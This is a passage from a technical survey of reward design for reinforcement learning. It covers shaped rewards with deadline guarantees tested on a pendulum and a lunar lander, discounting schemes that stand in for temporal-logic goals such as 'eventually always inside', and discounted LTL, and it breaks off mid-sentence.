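Raising γ to 0.999 makes the penalty reasonable but the test stricter. To pass, a system that arrives at step 400 and later leaves for good must now stay through step 3467. Although the penalty is smaller, its weight fades ten times more slowly, and the margin above σ has shrunk to about 0.11 σ. The discount factor that suits the learner's arithmetic is therefore a poor choice for a task in which the system eventually has to leave. This hardly matters for the pendulum, since the rod should stay up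 after step 1000, but it matters a good deal for a robot that must hold a part in place for a minute and then fetch the next one.

### Choosing the constants

Algorithm 1 of De Lellis and colleagues turns the conditions into a procedure that needs no model of the system. Its inputs are the goal region, k_s, k_p, γ and a bounded base reward.

1. Compute U_out, U_in and L_in.
2. Choose σ above U_out/(1 − γ) + (U_in − L_in) γ^k_s / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^k_s)].
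3. Choose the bonus between the existence condition's lower limit and the late-entry condition's upper limit.
4. Choose the penalty below the early-exit condition's limit.
5. Add the bonus and penalty to the base reward.

The limit in step 2 comes from requiring the interval in step 3 to contain at least one number, so the procedure always finishes. It picks values at random within the permitted ranges.

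Randomly chosen values satisfy the theorem, but the choice of σ matters a lot in practice once there is a base reward. For the pendulum, the limit in step 2 is about −1.6, so σ = 0 is allowed. The largest bonus would then be 2.7 and the penalty about −6 million. The base reward can subtract up to 16.27 a step while the rod is still swinging, and a later bonus of 2.7 a step does not easily offset that, so many good trajectories would end up below the threshold.

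A further result measures this effect. Take any k_z no later than k_s. If

r_in > [σ(1 − γ) − L_out (1 − γ^(k_z−1))]/γ^(k_z−1) − L_in,

then every trajectory that enters by step k_z and stays forever has a return above σ, even if it earned the worst possible base reward on the way. With σ = 0 and the largest bonus, the formula gives k_z = 15, less than a second of simulated time. De Lellis and colleagues chose σ = 10,000 instead, and the same calculation then gives k_z = 486. At that scale the bonuses dwarf the base reward, so the test passes any permanent arrival except possibly one in the last 14 steps before the deadline. The price is a penalty thousands of times larger than the one for σ = 0.

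The goal region may also move, as when a robot has to follow a reference path. The analysis goes through with one pair of bounds on the base reward in place of two. (The reward then depends on where the region currently is, so the state has to include that too.)

### From returns to policies

The theorem applies to individual trajectories, and a lemma extends it to the policies a learner searches over. If some policy's return from the initial state is above σ, the optimal policy's return is too, so its trajectory is acceptable. An engineer who has shaped the reward can therefore run any algorithm that finds an optimal policy.

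The lemma assumes that some policy has a return above σ, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of a compliant policy. Consider a drone that needs 400 steps to reach its hovering position and whose battery forces it to leave at step 1201. Let γ = 0.99, with no base reward and the largest bonus. Flying there directly comfortably satisfies k_s = 500 and k_p = 1000. The bonuses add 2.76 σ to the return, but the forced exit subtracts about 20 σ, for a total of −17.3 σ. Staying away forever returns 0. Under the shaped reward, the optimal policy therefore never enters the region, even though a compliant policy exists. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its precondition fails.

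In general, one cannot tell in advance whether the precondition holds. De Lellis and colleagues point out that this depends on the dynamics, and that checking it amounts to solving a reachability problem with two deadlines, which is much harder than finding a sequence of states on paper.

Theorem III.17 is meant to let the engineer check a policy after learning, using the learned action values. The greedy policy takes the action with the largest Q(x, u) in each state. Suppose max_u Q(x, u) and the greedy policy's true return from x lie on the same side of σ. Then the policy is acceptable from x if max_u Q(x, u) is above σ. The assumption holds whenever the error in Q is smaller than the distance between the true return and σ, but the engineer does not know the true return and so cannot compute this distance. Algorithms such as Q-learning converge under suitable conditions, so if the true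 return is not exactly σ, the error becomes small enough after finitely many updates, but the convergence proof does not give the number of updates needed.

The theorem is useful because a table of Q-values covers many starting states at once, without a simulation from each. Applying it to a state x_k in the middle of a run restarts both time limits, so it guarantees entry within k_s steps of step k and no exit for k_p steps after it. For example, a value above σ at step 300 of a pendulum run guarantees that the rod arrives by step 800. Only a value above σ at the initial state certifies the original deadline of step 500.

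### The pendulum experiment

For the pendulum, De Lellis and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the observed reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. They divided the angle into about 40 values, the angular velocity into about 38 and the torque into about 26, with finer divisions near the upright position and near zero speed and torque. The table therefore has roughly 40,000 entries. (Proofs that Q-learning converges assume that the true system has finitely many states, so they do not directly cover a coarse table laid over a continuous pendulum.)

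With γ = 0.99 and σ = 10,000, the formulas give a bonus of about 15,200 per step. The published penalty is −3.50 × 10¹⁰, but the stated condition gives −3.47 × 10¹⁰. Using the exponent k_p instead of k_p − 1 would produce this difference. The published value still satisfies the theorem, which only requires the penalty to be large enough in magnitude.

They trained five policies in independent sessions. Each training episode lasted 1,000 steps, and at every step the learner took a random action with probability 5%. The text gives 1,000 episodes per session, although the plotted learning curve runs to 10,000. When they tested the policies without random actions, all five swung the rod up and held it within the required times.

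Returns fell during training even though the policy was improving, because the learner was still exploring. An untrained policy rarely enters the goal region, so it rarely leaves it. As the policy improves, the rod reaches the region earlier and balances there for hundreds of steps, but the learner takes about 50 random actions per episode, and some of them push the rod out. A single exit at step 100 lowers the return by about 1.3 × 10¹⁰. The plot's vertical axis reaches down to −1.5 × 10¹⁰, so a threshold of 10,000 is indistinguishable from zero on it.

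Q-learning tolerates this because its update uses the best next action rather than the random one the learner may take. The penalty for a random push therefore lowers the value of that push but not of the good actions before it. An algorithm that evaluates the policy together with its random actions would average the exits into its values, and a fixed 5% of random actions could keep those values far below σ even if the greedy policy complied.

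De Lellis and colleagues suggest reducing the exploration rate in later episodes, though they add that there is no general rule for how fast. They also propose pausing training at intervals to simulate the greedy policy, and stopping once its return exceeds σ. But the threshold is unnecessary here, because one can check the simulated trajectory for compliance directly. That check gives the right answer in every case, including the compliant trajectories that the return test misses.

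It is therefore unclear how far the experiment supports the theory, despite its perfect score. The five successes show that the shaped reward can lead a learner to compliant policies. De Lellis and colleagues also take them as a sign that learning found the optimal policy, but a policy can comply without being optimal. They present the pendulum experiment as a validation of Theorem III.17, but in the 2023 version they plot trajectories and training returns and do not compare the learned Q-values with σ. They also do not report a run with the base reward alone, which would show how much the bonus and penalty contributed.

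### The lunar lander experiment

In the second test, a spacecraft with three thrusters must land on a pad. Its state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt, the rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. At every step it fires one thruster or none. The goal region contains the states in which the craft is upright and motionless on the pad with both legs down. The deadlines are again k_s = 500 and k_p = 1000.

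This state is too large for a convenient table, so De Lellis and colleagues used Double DQN. This method approximates Q with a neural network and uses a second copy of the network to reduce overestimation. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it in five sessions of 1,000 episodes each, with random actions 10% of the time.

They took the base reward to lie between −100 and 100, and to be 100 at rest on the pad. A craft that never landed could then collect 100 at every step, for a discounted return of 10,000, so σ had to be larger than that. They chose 12,000, which gave a bonus of about 3,040 and a penalty of about −6.93 × 10⁹. The wide range of the base reward weakens the converse guarantee considerably. By the formula for k_z, a return above σ is certain only if the craft lands by step 268 and stays. If it lands between steps 269 and 500, whether the return exceeds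 σ depends on the rewards earned during the descent.

In all five sessions the learned policies landed the craft in time and kept it on the pad. The average training returns also rose above σ without the collapse seen on the pendulum, because the simulator ended each training episode as soon as the craft had landed correctly. During training the craft could therefore never leave the pad after landing and incur the penalty for doing so. In the test runs the simulation continued after landing.

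This also means that a training return above 12,000 did not certify a landing in the sense of the theorem, because the episode ended too early to show whether the craft would stay until step 1000. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the method for a neural network, which is learning from a rare reward of minus seven billion. Staying put is easy for a lander anyway, because gravity keeps it on the ground when its engines are off, whereas the rod needs constant correction.

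### Sparse rewards and random dynamics

De Lellis and colleagues note that the bonus and penalty can be far larger than the base reward and occur only rarely, which makes the reward sparse and learning harder, especially with neural networks. They recommend making both as small as the conditions allow. The calculations above suggest that this has limited effect, because a long permanence time keeps the penalty enormous relative to the bonus unless γ is very close to one.

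Three of the paper's five authors returned to the problem as supervisors of a proposed doctoral project, described in *Controlling Reinforcement Learning* (2024) from MERC, a doctoral programme on risk and complexity at the Scuola Superiore Meridionale in Naples. The proposal repeats the criticism and explains that the shaped reward jumps sharply between neighbouring states, which makes the value function hard for a network to approximate. The project was to replace the jumps with smooth functions, starting with ones that resemble a physical system's energy.

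Other work on guaranteed rewards has met the same obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves that a certain reward has the same optimal policy as a constrained control problem, but only if the term that guides the learner towards its target has zero weight. The proof also needs a bound on the total control cost, which is hard to estimate beforehand. The paper calls this setup impractical and recommends a reward that includes guidance. By contrast, Algorithm 1 allows guidance in the base reward without invalidating the theorem, but this reduces coverage, as the lander's k_z of 268 shows.

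The theorem about trajectories holds for any sequence of states, so it remains true when the dynamics are stochastic. The step from trajectories to policies fails, however, because the learner then maximises an average of returns, and some returns can fall below σ even when the average is above it. De Lellis and colleagues list an extension to stochastic dynamics as future work, and the doctoral proposal also mentions probabilistic guarantees.

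No such extension seems to have appeared by April 2026. MERC's *List of Publications* (2026) includes the 2024 journal article, and its later entries on stochastic systems concern the control of groups of agents. The publication list of the first author, De Lellis, contains no extension either. Papers by other researchers handle the random case differently. *R2L* (2025) augments the state with the return still needed to reach a threshold and maximises the probability of reaching it. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* uses no return threshold, but relies on a fallback policy to bound the probability that the system enters a neighbourhood of the goal and remains there.

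## Using discounted reward as a stand-in for a temporal-logic formula

When outcomes are random, the usual aim is to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Designers can choose any reward and discounting scheme for this purpose, as long as the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

For a bounded formula, a reward that a monitor gives once, on success, can already serve as the stand-in. Unbounded formulas are harder because no finite recording is enough to determine whether they hold. The example below is "eventually always inside".

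### An automaton with one guess

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite run and accepts it if transitions marked as accepting occur infinitely often.

No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy "eventually always inside". If one did, it would have to take an accepting transition at some point while the state stayed inside, since staying inside forever satisfies the formula. The state could then leave for one step, return, and stay inside until the next accepting transition. Repeating this forever gives a run that has infinitely many accepting transitions but also leaves the region infinitely often, so the automaton would accept a run that it should reject.

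A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem by allowing a restricted kind of choice. Its first part contains no accepting transitions. At a moment of its choosing, the policy may jump from there into the second part, where the observations alone determine every transition and there is no way back. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the automaton for the example, which has three states:

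- "Undecided" is the starting state. The automaton stays there, whatever happens, until the policy jumps to "committed".
- "Committed" lasts as long as the state is inside the goal region, and each such step is an accepting transition. One step outside changes it to "failed".
- "Failed" is final and has no accepting transitions.

The jump is an extra action that leaves the environment unchanged and serves as a guess that the state will never leave the region again. If the state does leave after the jump, the run fails, but jumping late does no harm. For the pendulum, a good policy swings the rod up, steadies it and only then jumps.

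As with a reward machine, the policy acts on the pair (environment state, automaton state). With an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, choosing well among its transitions could require knowledge of future events. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use automata constructed so that the best achievable probability of infinitely many accepting transitions equals the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains for many LTL tasks at once, also uses these automata.

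If the system is finite and the policy fixed, every run ends up, with probability 1, in a closed class, which is a set of states that the run cannot leave and in which it keeps revisiting every state. The run satisfies the formula if that class contains an accepting transition. The goal is therefore to maximise the probability of ending up in an accepting class. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could find these classes by analysing the graph, but a learner has to use rewards to find them.

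### How plain discounting misranks policies

The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting transition, with the usual discount factor γ. Take one policy that reaches the goal region at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never, and another that always reaches it at step 100. Both stay there once they arrive. Their expected returns are

0.6/(1 − γ) and γ⁹⁹/(1 − γ).

The second policy satisfies the formula with certainty, but it has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ⁹⁹ exceeds 0.6, which requires γ to be above about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, γ⁹⁹ is 0.37, so the learner chooses the gamble. If the gamble succeeded 99% of the time, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999.

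Raising γ to correct one kind of error makes another kind worse. Suppose the policy that always succeeds also arrives at step 1, but from then on takes an accepting transition only every second step, like a robot that shuttles between two stations. Its return is 1/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 0.6/(1 − γ) only if 1/(1 + γ) > 0.6, that is, only if γ < 2/3.

The example comes from Voloshin and colleagues, who write that plain discounting prefers the gamble at every γ once its chance of success α exceeds one half. By their formula, this holds only for γ above 1/α − 1. The claim becomes true if the shuttling policy arrives one step later, at step 2. The comparison is then between γ/(1 + γ) and α. Since γ/(1 + γ) never exceeds one half, no discount factor ranks the two policies correctly when α is above one half.

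Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) give a more realistic example in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling electrical wire blocks the corridor between two of them. The robot can retrace its steps on every round to avoid the wire, or it can try to fix it, with a one in five chance of being permanently disabled. A discounted reward for each completed round favours the repair. If all corridors are equally long, a round takes four corridors after a successful repair and six without one. In the long run, the repair therefore earns an average of 0.8/4 = 0.2 rounds per corridor and the safe route 1/6 ≈ 0.17, so raising the discount factor towards 1 does not change the preference. They propose putting satisfaction of the formula first and using the discounted reward only to choose among policies that do equally well on it.

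A different mistake undermined the first scheme for learning from LTL formulas without a model, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014. It used Rabin automata, which are deterministic but have a more complicated acceptance condition: there are several pairs of "good" and "bad" transitions, and a run has to satisfy at least one pair. The learner receives rewards for one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can fail, using an example with four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, may settle in either neighbouring cell, and must avoid the cell diagonally opposite. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But a learner rewarded for only one of the two neighbouring cells will leave the other if it lands there, and so risk entering the forbidden cell. If each move is equally likely to go in either direction, the learner succeeds only two-thirds of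 the time.

### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues replace "infinitely often" with the goal of reaching a target state, which they add to the combined system. They choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it ends in the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The learner earns a reward only for reaching the target.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions would have to survive infinitely many such draws, so it reaches the target with probability 1. A run with only k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. Let a be the probability that a policy satisfies the automaton's condition, p the probability that it reaches the target, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a closed class. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ),

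a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f.

Any error overstates the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. Suppose the policy jumps to "committed", holds the rod up for 500 steps and then drops it. It never satisfies the formula, but it reaches the target with probability 0.993 when ζ = 0.99 and 0.049 when ζ = 0.9999.

A finite system has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current pair of states, so there is a smallest gap in a between the best of them and the rest. If (1 − ζ) f is smaller than this gap for every policy, no inferior policy can overtake the best in discounted reward. Every ζ above some threshold therefore gives an optimal policy. For example, if the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the next best 75%, and f is at most 50, any ζ above 0.999 is enough. But the learner has access to neither the gap nor f, so it cannot use the theorem to choose ζ.

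If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in principle, because only such policies reach the target with certainty, but ζ still matters in practice. In one test by Hahn and colleagues, the first action leads into one of two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting class, while the other has none until it ends in an accepting class. The model has 41 states. If each chain has 20 of them, the wrong choice reaches the target with probability 1 − 2⁻²⁰ at ζ = 0.5, about one in a million short of certainty. Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps did not distinguish the chains at low ζ, and the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher ζ the success probability jumped to 1, though the estimate for the wrong chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

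The experiments covered 21 small models with between 3 and 122 environment states, and a model checker given the full model of each system confirmed the learned probabilities. In 19 of the models, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula is 1, so in theory any ζ would have worked. The results therefore provide little evidence about how hard it is to find a suitable ζ when no policy is certain to satisfy the formula.

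A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.9999, a run takes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions to reach the target, and fewer than one in a hundred 80-step episodes would yield a reward.

### Discounting only when a reward arrives

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward the learner throughout the run and use two discount factors. They mark states rather than transitions as accepting, which doesn't change the idea. In an accepting state the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factors of all the states visited before it.

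If a run visits an accepting state at every step, its return is (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. If n other states come between one accepting visit and the next, the return counted from an accepting visit is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ), or roughly 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

With equal factors and n = 1 this is about one half, which is the shuttling robot's handicap. The handicap disappears if γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B does. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy tends to its probability of satisfying the automaton's condition as γ tends to 1, provided that γ_B also tends to 1 and

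(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

Setting 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)² would satisfy this. They also prove that each finite system has a threshold below 1 such that every γ above it gives a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Like ζ, this threshold depends on the smallest gap between policies, which is unknown.

The experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A run that passes through 100 other states between visits to an accepting state then has a value of 0.91. With 1,000 other states between visits, the value is only 0.50, even though the run satisfies the formula with certainty in both cases. These settings therefore suit a small grid but not a patrol with long rounds, where a shorter but riskier round could have a higher value.

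*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shows that one discount factor is enough. It keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition instead of only at the target. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, so the expected total is p/(1 − ζ), and the ranking of policies stays the same. The random ending can then be replaced by a discount factor, just as a constant probability of stopping can in ordinary discounting. The first accepting transition has weight 1, the second ζ and the third ζ², and the steps in between add no discounting. The rewards now start early in the run, and the thresholds proved for ζ still apply.

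Voloshin and colleagues call the same weighting eventual discounting and write γ instead of ζ. When returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, a run with k accepting visits has a return of 1 − γᵏ, and a satisfying run has a return of 1. The next table compares the schemes on the policies from the two misranking examples. All returns are scaled so that a run with an accepting visit at every step has a return of 1.

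| Scheme | Succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.6 | Always succeeds, at step 100 | Always succeeds, accepting every second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Plain discounting, γ = 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Eventual discounting, any γ | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| True probability | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, Voloshin and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy's success probability can fall short of the best achievable. The shortfall is at most

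2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on runs that end up violating the formula. If O is 50, the bound is 1.005 at γ = 0.99, which says nothing about a probability, 0.1 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because their own lemma shows that the scaled return never underestimates the probability of success, so only the error of the chosen policy counts.

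O is finite if there are finitely many policies to choose from. With continuous states and actions, O can be infinite, which makes the bound vacuous. For example, one pendulum policy might balance the rod for a thousand steps before dropping it, another for a million, and so on without limit. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that such policies look successful for as long as anyone could watch, and suggest accepting correct behaviour over a long but finite time.

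This difficulty doesn't arise for bounded formulas. If the monitor for the pendulum's deadlines treats only the label "passed" as accepting, a failing run makes no accepting visits, so O is 0 and the scaled return equals the probability of success at any γ. Eventual discounting therefore handles a deadline exactly, but the automaton has to count the steps.

### When waiting costs nothing

Eventual discounting is the two-factor scheme with γ set to 1. That gives it the correct ranking in the table, but it also removes the contraction on which the convergence of learning usually rests. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what can go wrong with three states. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and both of these repeat forever. The Bellman equation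 gives

V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(accepting), V(rejecting) = V(rejecting).

The only solution to the first equation is 1, but any number solves the second. A learner that settles on V(rejecting) = 2 will choose the wrong action, and further updates will never correct it. Bozkurt and colleagues had made a similar point about undiscounted Q-learning, which cannot lower any of its estimates if they all start at 1.

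Xuan and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the Bellman equation has a unique solution if γ is below 1. With γ = 1, the true values are the only solution in which every state in a rejecting closed class has the value 0. A learner can meet this condition without information about which classes are rejecting by starting every estimate at 0. Rejecting classes have no rewards and no way out, so updates leave their estimates at 0.

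Starting from 0 also restores convergence, as Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show. A single update may not shrink the largest error, but every state outside the rejecting classes has some path to an accepting state or into a rejecting class, so discounting elsewhere gradually reduces its error. Let n be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes and ε the smallest positive transition probability. After every n + 1 updates, the bound on the largest error shrinks by the factor

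1 − (1 − γ_B) εⁿ.

In the example with three states and no randomness, γ_B is 0.99 and n is 2, so the error falls by at least 1% every three updates. Reducing it a hundredfold therefore takes at most 1,377 updates. Randomness makes the guarantee much weaker. With ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the same reduction could take about 5 × 10¹³ updates in the worst case, though real systems may converge far sooner.

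Both results are about evaluating a fixed policy. Xuan and Wang leave open whether they extend to value iteration and Q-learning, because the policy changes as those algorithms run. A group of states from which the old policy reached the goal may become a rejecting class under the new policy while the value estimates for those states are still positive.

Even correct values do not always determine a good policy. In their 2018 experiments, Hahn and colleagues found the same tie between actions that So and colleagues found with "eventually reach 1", where delaying the decisive move does not lower the value. Hahn and colleagues' software chooses at random among all actions with the highest value, so it takes the accepting one again and again. A γ slightly below 1 outside the accepting states would break the tie and make the solution unique, but it would restore some of the preference for speed.

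### Experiments with learned policies

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on a grid of 20 cells. The formula required the robot to settle forever in one of two kinds of safe cell and never to enter an unsafe one. The robot moved as intended 80% of the time and slipped to each side 10% of the time. The automaton had four states, so there were 80 combinations of cell and automaton state. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, Q-learning had found a policy that reaches safety with probability 1. The policy avoids the shortest route, on which the robot would enter an unsafe cell with probability 0.2.

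The estimates came close to the true probabilities in most cells, although the rewards within one episode add up to at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Q-learning's estimates can exceed this limit because they use the estimated value of the next state, which can reflect rewards beyond the end of the episode. In a second test, a robot had to repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, and alert an adult if the baby woke up. The formula for this task needed an automaton with 47 states and a combined system with 940.

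Voloshin and colleagues extended the approach to continuous control, where rewards are rare because an accepting visit may require a long sequence of correct steps. Because the automaton's rules are known, the learner can work out after each real step how every automaton state would have changed, and it stores these imagined experiences too. A robot that has to alternate between a yellow and a red zone can then practise reaching red before it has learned to reach yellow.

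They tried this on five tasks, including "eventually always in the yellow zone". The learned policies appeared to do what the formulas required, and the imagined experiences sped up learning in all tasks except a driving simulator. But the experiments compared learners with and without these experiences, so they do not test eventual discounting against plain discounting. They also did not measure the probability of satisfaction, which they call an open problem for continuous systems.

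In 2026, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* extended the theory to a family of rewards and discount functions. It proved, under an assumption about the combined system, that for this family there are an upper limit on the rewards and a discount factor that make the best discounted policy also the most likely to satisfy the formula. As with the earlier thresholds, these constants exist for each system, but the theorem does not give their values. It also does not address whether one choice could work for all systems.

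Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a neural network trained to predict whether an unfinished run will go on to satisfy the specification. They point out that, in the worst case, the computation needed to build the automaton grows double-exponentially with the number of basic facts in the formula. The policy receives the network's internal features in place of the automaton's state and learns from rewards for complete runs of fixed length. On navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, they report that their method outperformed automaton-based methods, including CyclER, which rewards progress through the automaton.

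Their proof that these features can replace the automaton covers only specifications that a run satisfies by reaching an accepting state once, which excludes "eventually always inside". The proof also assumes that, under the policy that produced the training runs, different automaton states paired with the same environment state have clearly different probabilities of success. This assumption is unlikely to hold early in training, when almost every run fails and all these probabilities are close to zero.

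## Discounting the logic itself

A preference for early success is an error when the requirement is only to succeed. But engineers often want early success, and then the preference belongs in the specification. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) argues this using the example of a system that must answer every request. Ordinary LTL gives the same verdict whether the answer comes at once or after a year. A time bound helps only partly, because it divides the future into a few zones, while the difference between near and far is gradual. The paper therefore builds discounting into the formula's operators.

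### Operators that expire at random

Littman, Topcu and colleagues arrived at a similar design in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) because they were dissatisfied with rewards. In their example, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. The first action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. With the second, risky action, the agent reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets stuck in a bad state forever. The risky action is the right choice whenever p is below 1, because the first action never succeeds.

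Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ = 0.8. The risky action then has the higher expected return if

0.8(1 − p) − 5pr > 0.8 − r, that is, if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. At p = 0.2 or more, no positive r works, because getting stuck is penalized five times as much as passing through once. A reward machine that ends the run at the first bad state would solve the problem, so the example counts only against rewards without memory.

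Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires with probability 1 − λ at every step. "Eventually p" is true if p holds before the operator expires, and "always p" is true if p has not failed by then. If p first holds at step n, "eventually p" is therefore true with probability λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, "always p" is true with probability 1 − λⁿ.

With random expiry, the monitor doesn't have to count steps, so it tracks only events. In one example on a grid of 25 cells, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then reach a green cell. The grid and monitor together have 98 states. The optimal policy walks around a blue wall to reach red and then straight through the wall to reach green, because blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red. Littman and colleagues computed this policy from known transition probabilities,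 so the example does not test learning.

The meaning of nested operators is less clear. Suppose the specification is "eventually always inside", with λ = 0.99 for both operators, and the rod is in the goal region from step 0 and never leaves. In the construction by Littman and colleagues, the outer "eventually" can still expire while the inner "always" is running. The probability of success V then satisfies V = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 V, which gives about 0.50 for a perfect trajectory. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) instead defines the nesting so that the outer operator only has to last until the stay begins, and the same trajectory gets 1.

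### Values between 0 and 1

Discounted LTL, the logic of Almagor and colleagues, involves no random expiry. It assigns each formula a value between 0 and 1 on a given trajectory. Almagor and colleagues allow any weights that decrease strictly towards zero, and they keep the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, adapt the logic to learning. They use powers of λ as weights and discount every temporal operator, though different operators may have different factors. "Or" and "and" work as they do for robustness, and "always" is still short for "not eventually not". The other rules are:

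- a basic fact has the value 1 if it holds now and 0 if it does not;
- "not φ" has 1 minus the value of φ;
- "next φ" has λ times the value of φ one step later;
- "eventually φ" has the largest value, over all steps i, of λⁱ times the value of φ from step i onwards.

For a basic fact p, these rules give the same values as geometric LTL, λⁿ and 1 − λⁿ. But a formula that is contradictory in ordinary LTL can have a positive value in discounted LTL. For example, no trajectory can satisfy "always inside and eventually outside" in ordinary LTL, but in discounted LTL a trajectory that first leaves at step n gets the smaller of 1 − λⁿ and λⁿ. The best choice is to leave at step 69 when λ = 0.99 and at step 693 when λ = 0.999, for a value of almost exactly one half in both cases.

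A formula that mixes discounted and ordinary operators may have no best trajectory. Suppose a formula requires both a discounted "always inside" and an ordinary "eventually outside". Leaving later raises the value towards 1, but never leaving gives 0. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, therefore look for a path whose value is within a chosen margin of the supremum.

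### A short stay early or a long stay late

For the pendulum, the natural formula is "eventually always inside", with a factor λ1 for "eventually" and λ2 for "always". Consider a stay of m steps that begins at step n. Counted from its start, "always inside" has the value 1 − λ2^m, and the outer operator multiplies this by λ1ⁿ. Counting from a later step of the same stay lowers both factors. The stay is therefore worth

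λ1ⁿ (1 − λ2^m),

and the trajectory gets the value of its best stay. The formula contains no deadline and no minimum duration, so a long enough stay can make up for a late arrival and an early arrival for a short stay.

| Stay in the goal region | λ1 = λ2 = 0.99 | λ1 = 0.999, λ2 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps from step 100 | 0.0073 | 0.018 |
| 50 steps from step 100 | 0.145 | 0.357 |
| 200 steps from step 200 | 0.116 | 0.709 |
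| 501 steps from step 500 | 0.0065 | 0.602 |

With both factors at 0.99, the 50-step stay scores higher than the 200-step stay, even if the engineer needs 200 steps and doesn't mind waiting for them. The rod in the last row arrives exactly at the pendulum's deadline and stays through step 1000, as required, but it scores lower than a rod that enters at step 100 and falls out two steps later. Raising λ1 to 0.999 reduces the penalty for waiting and corrects both rankings.

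The trade-off between staying longer and arriving earlier also changes with the length of the stay. With a discount factor of 0.99, one more step in the region is worth about 1.5 steps of earlier arrival if the stay has lasted 50 steps, but only 0.15 if it has lasted 200. An engineer who chooses the discount factors is also setting all of these trade-offs, which are harder to judge than a deadline.

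Because the discounted value counts only the best stay, a learner that maximises it may gain nothing by swinging the rod up again after a fall. Suppose the rod stays up for 50 steps from step 100 and then falls. A later stay that begins at step n is worth at most λ1ⁿ, which from step 193 onwards is less than the first stay's value of 0.145. A rod that returns at step 200 and remains upright forever therefore scores no more than one that never returns, although only the first satisfies "eventually always inside" in ordinary LTL.

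### From a threshold to a deadline

A high enough value does imply a deadline and a minimum stay. If a trajectory's value is above v, it contains a stay with λ1ⁿ(1 − λ2^m) > v. Neither factor exceeds 1, so each of them must itself be above v, which gives

n < log v / log λ1 and m > log(1 − v) / log λ2.

Choosing v at least as large as both λ1^(T+1) and 1 − λ2^(M−1) guarantees arrival by step T and a stay of at least M steps.

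For T = 500 and M = 501, the factors λ1 = 0.999 and λ2 = 0.9982 allow v = 0.999^501, or about 0.606. Every trajectory with a value above v satisfies the fixed-stay formula with T = d = 500. Such a trajectory may still violate De Lellis and colleagues' stricter definition, because the rod may have entered and left the region before its best stay. If both factors were 0.99, v would have to be at least 0.993, which only a rod already in the region at step 0 could exceed.

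The test is also conservative. Given the arrival step n, the value exceeds v only if

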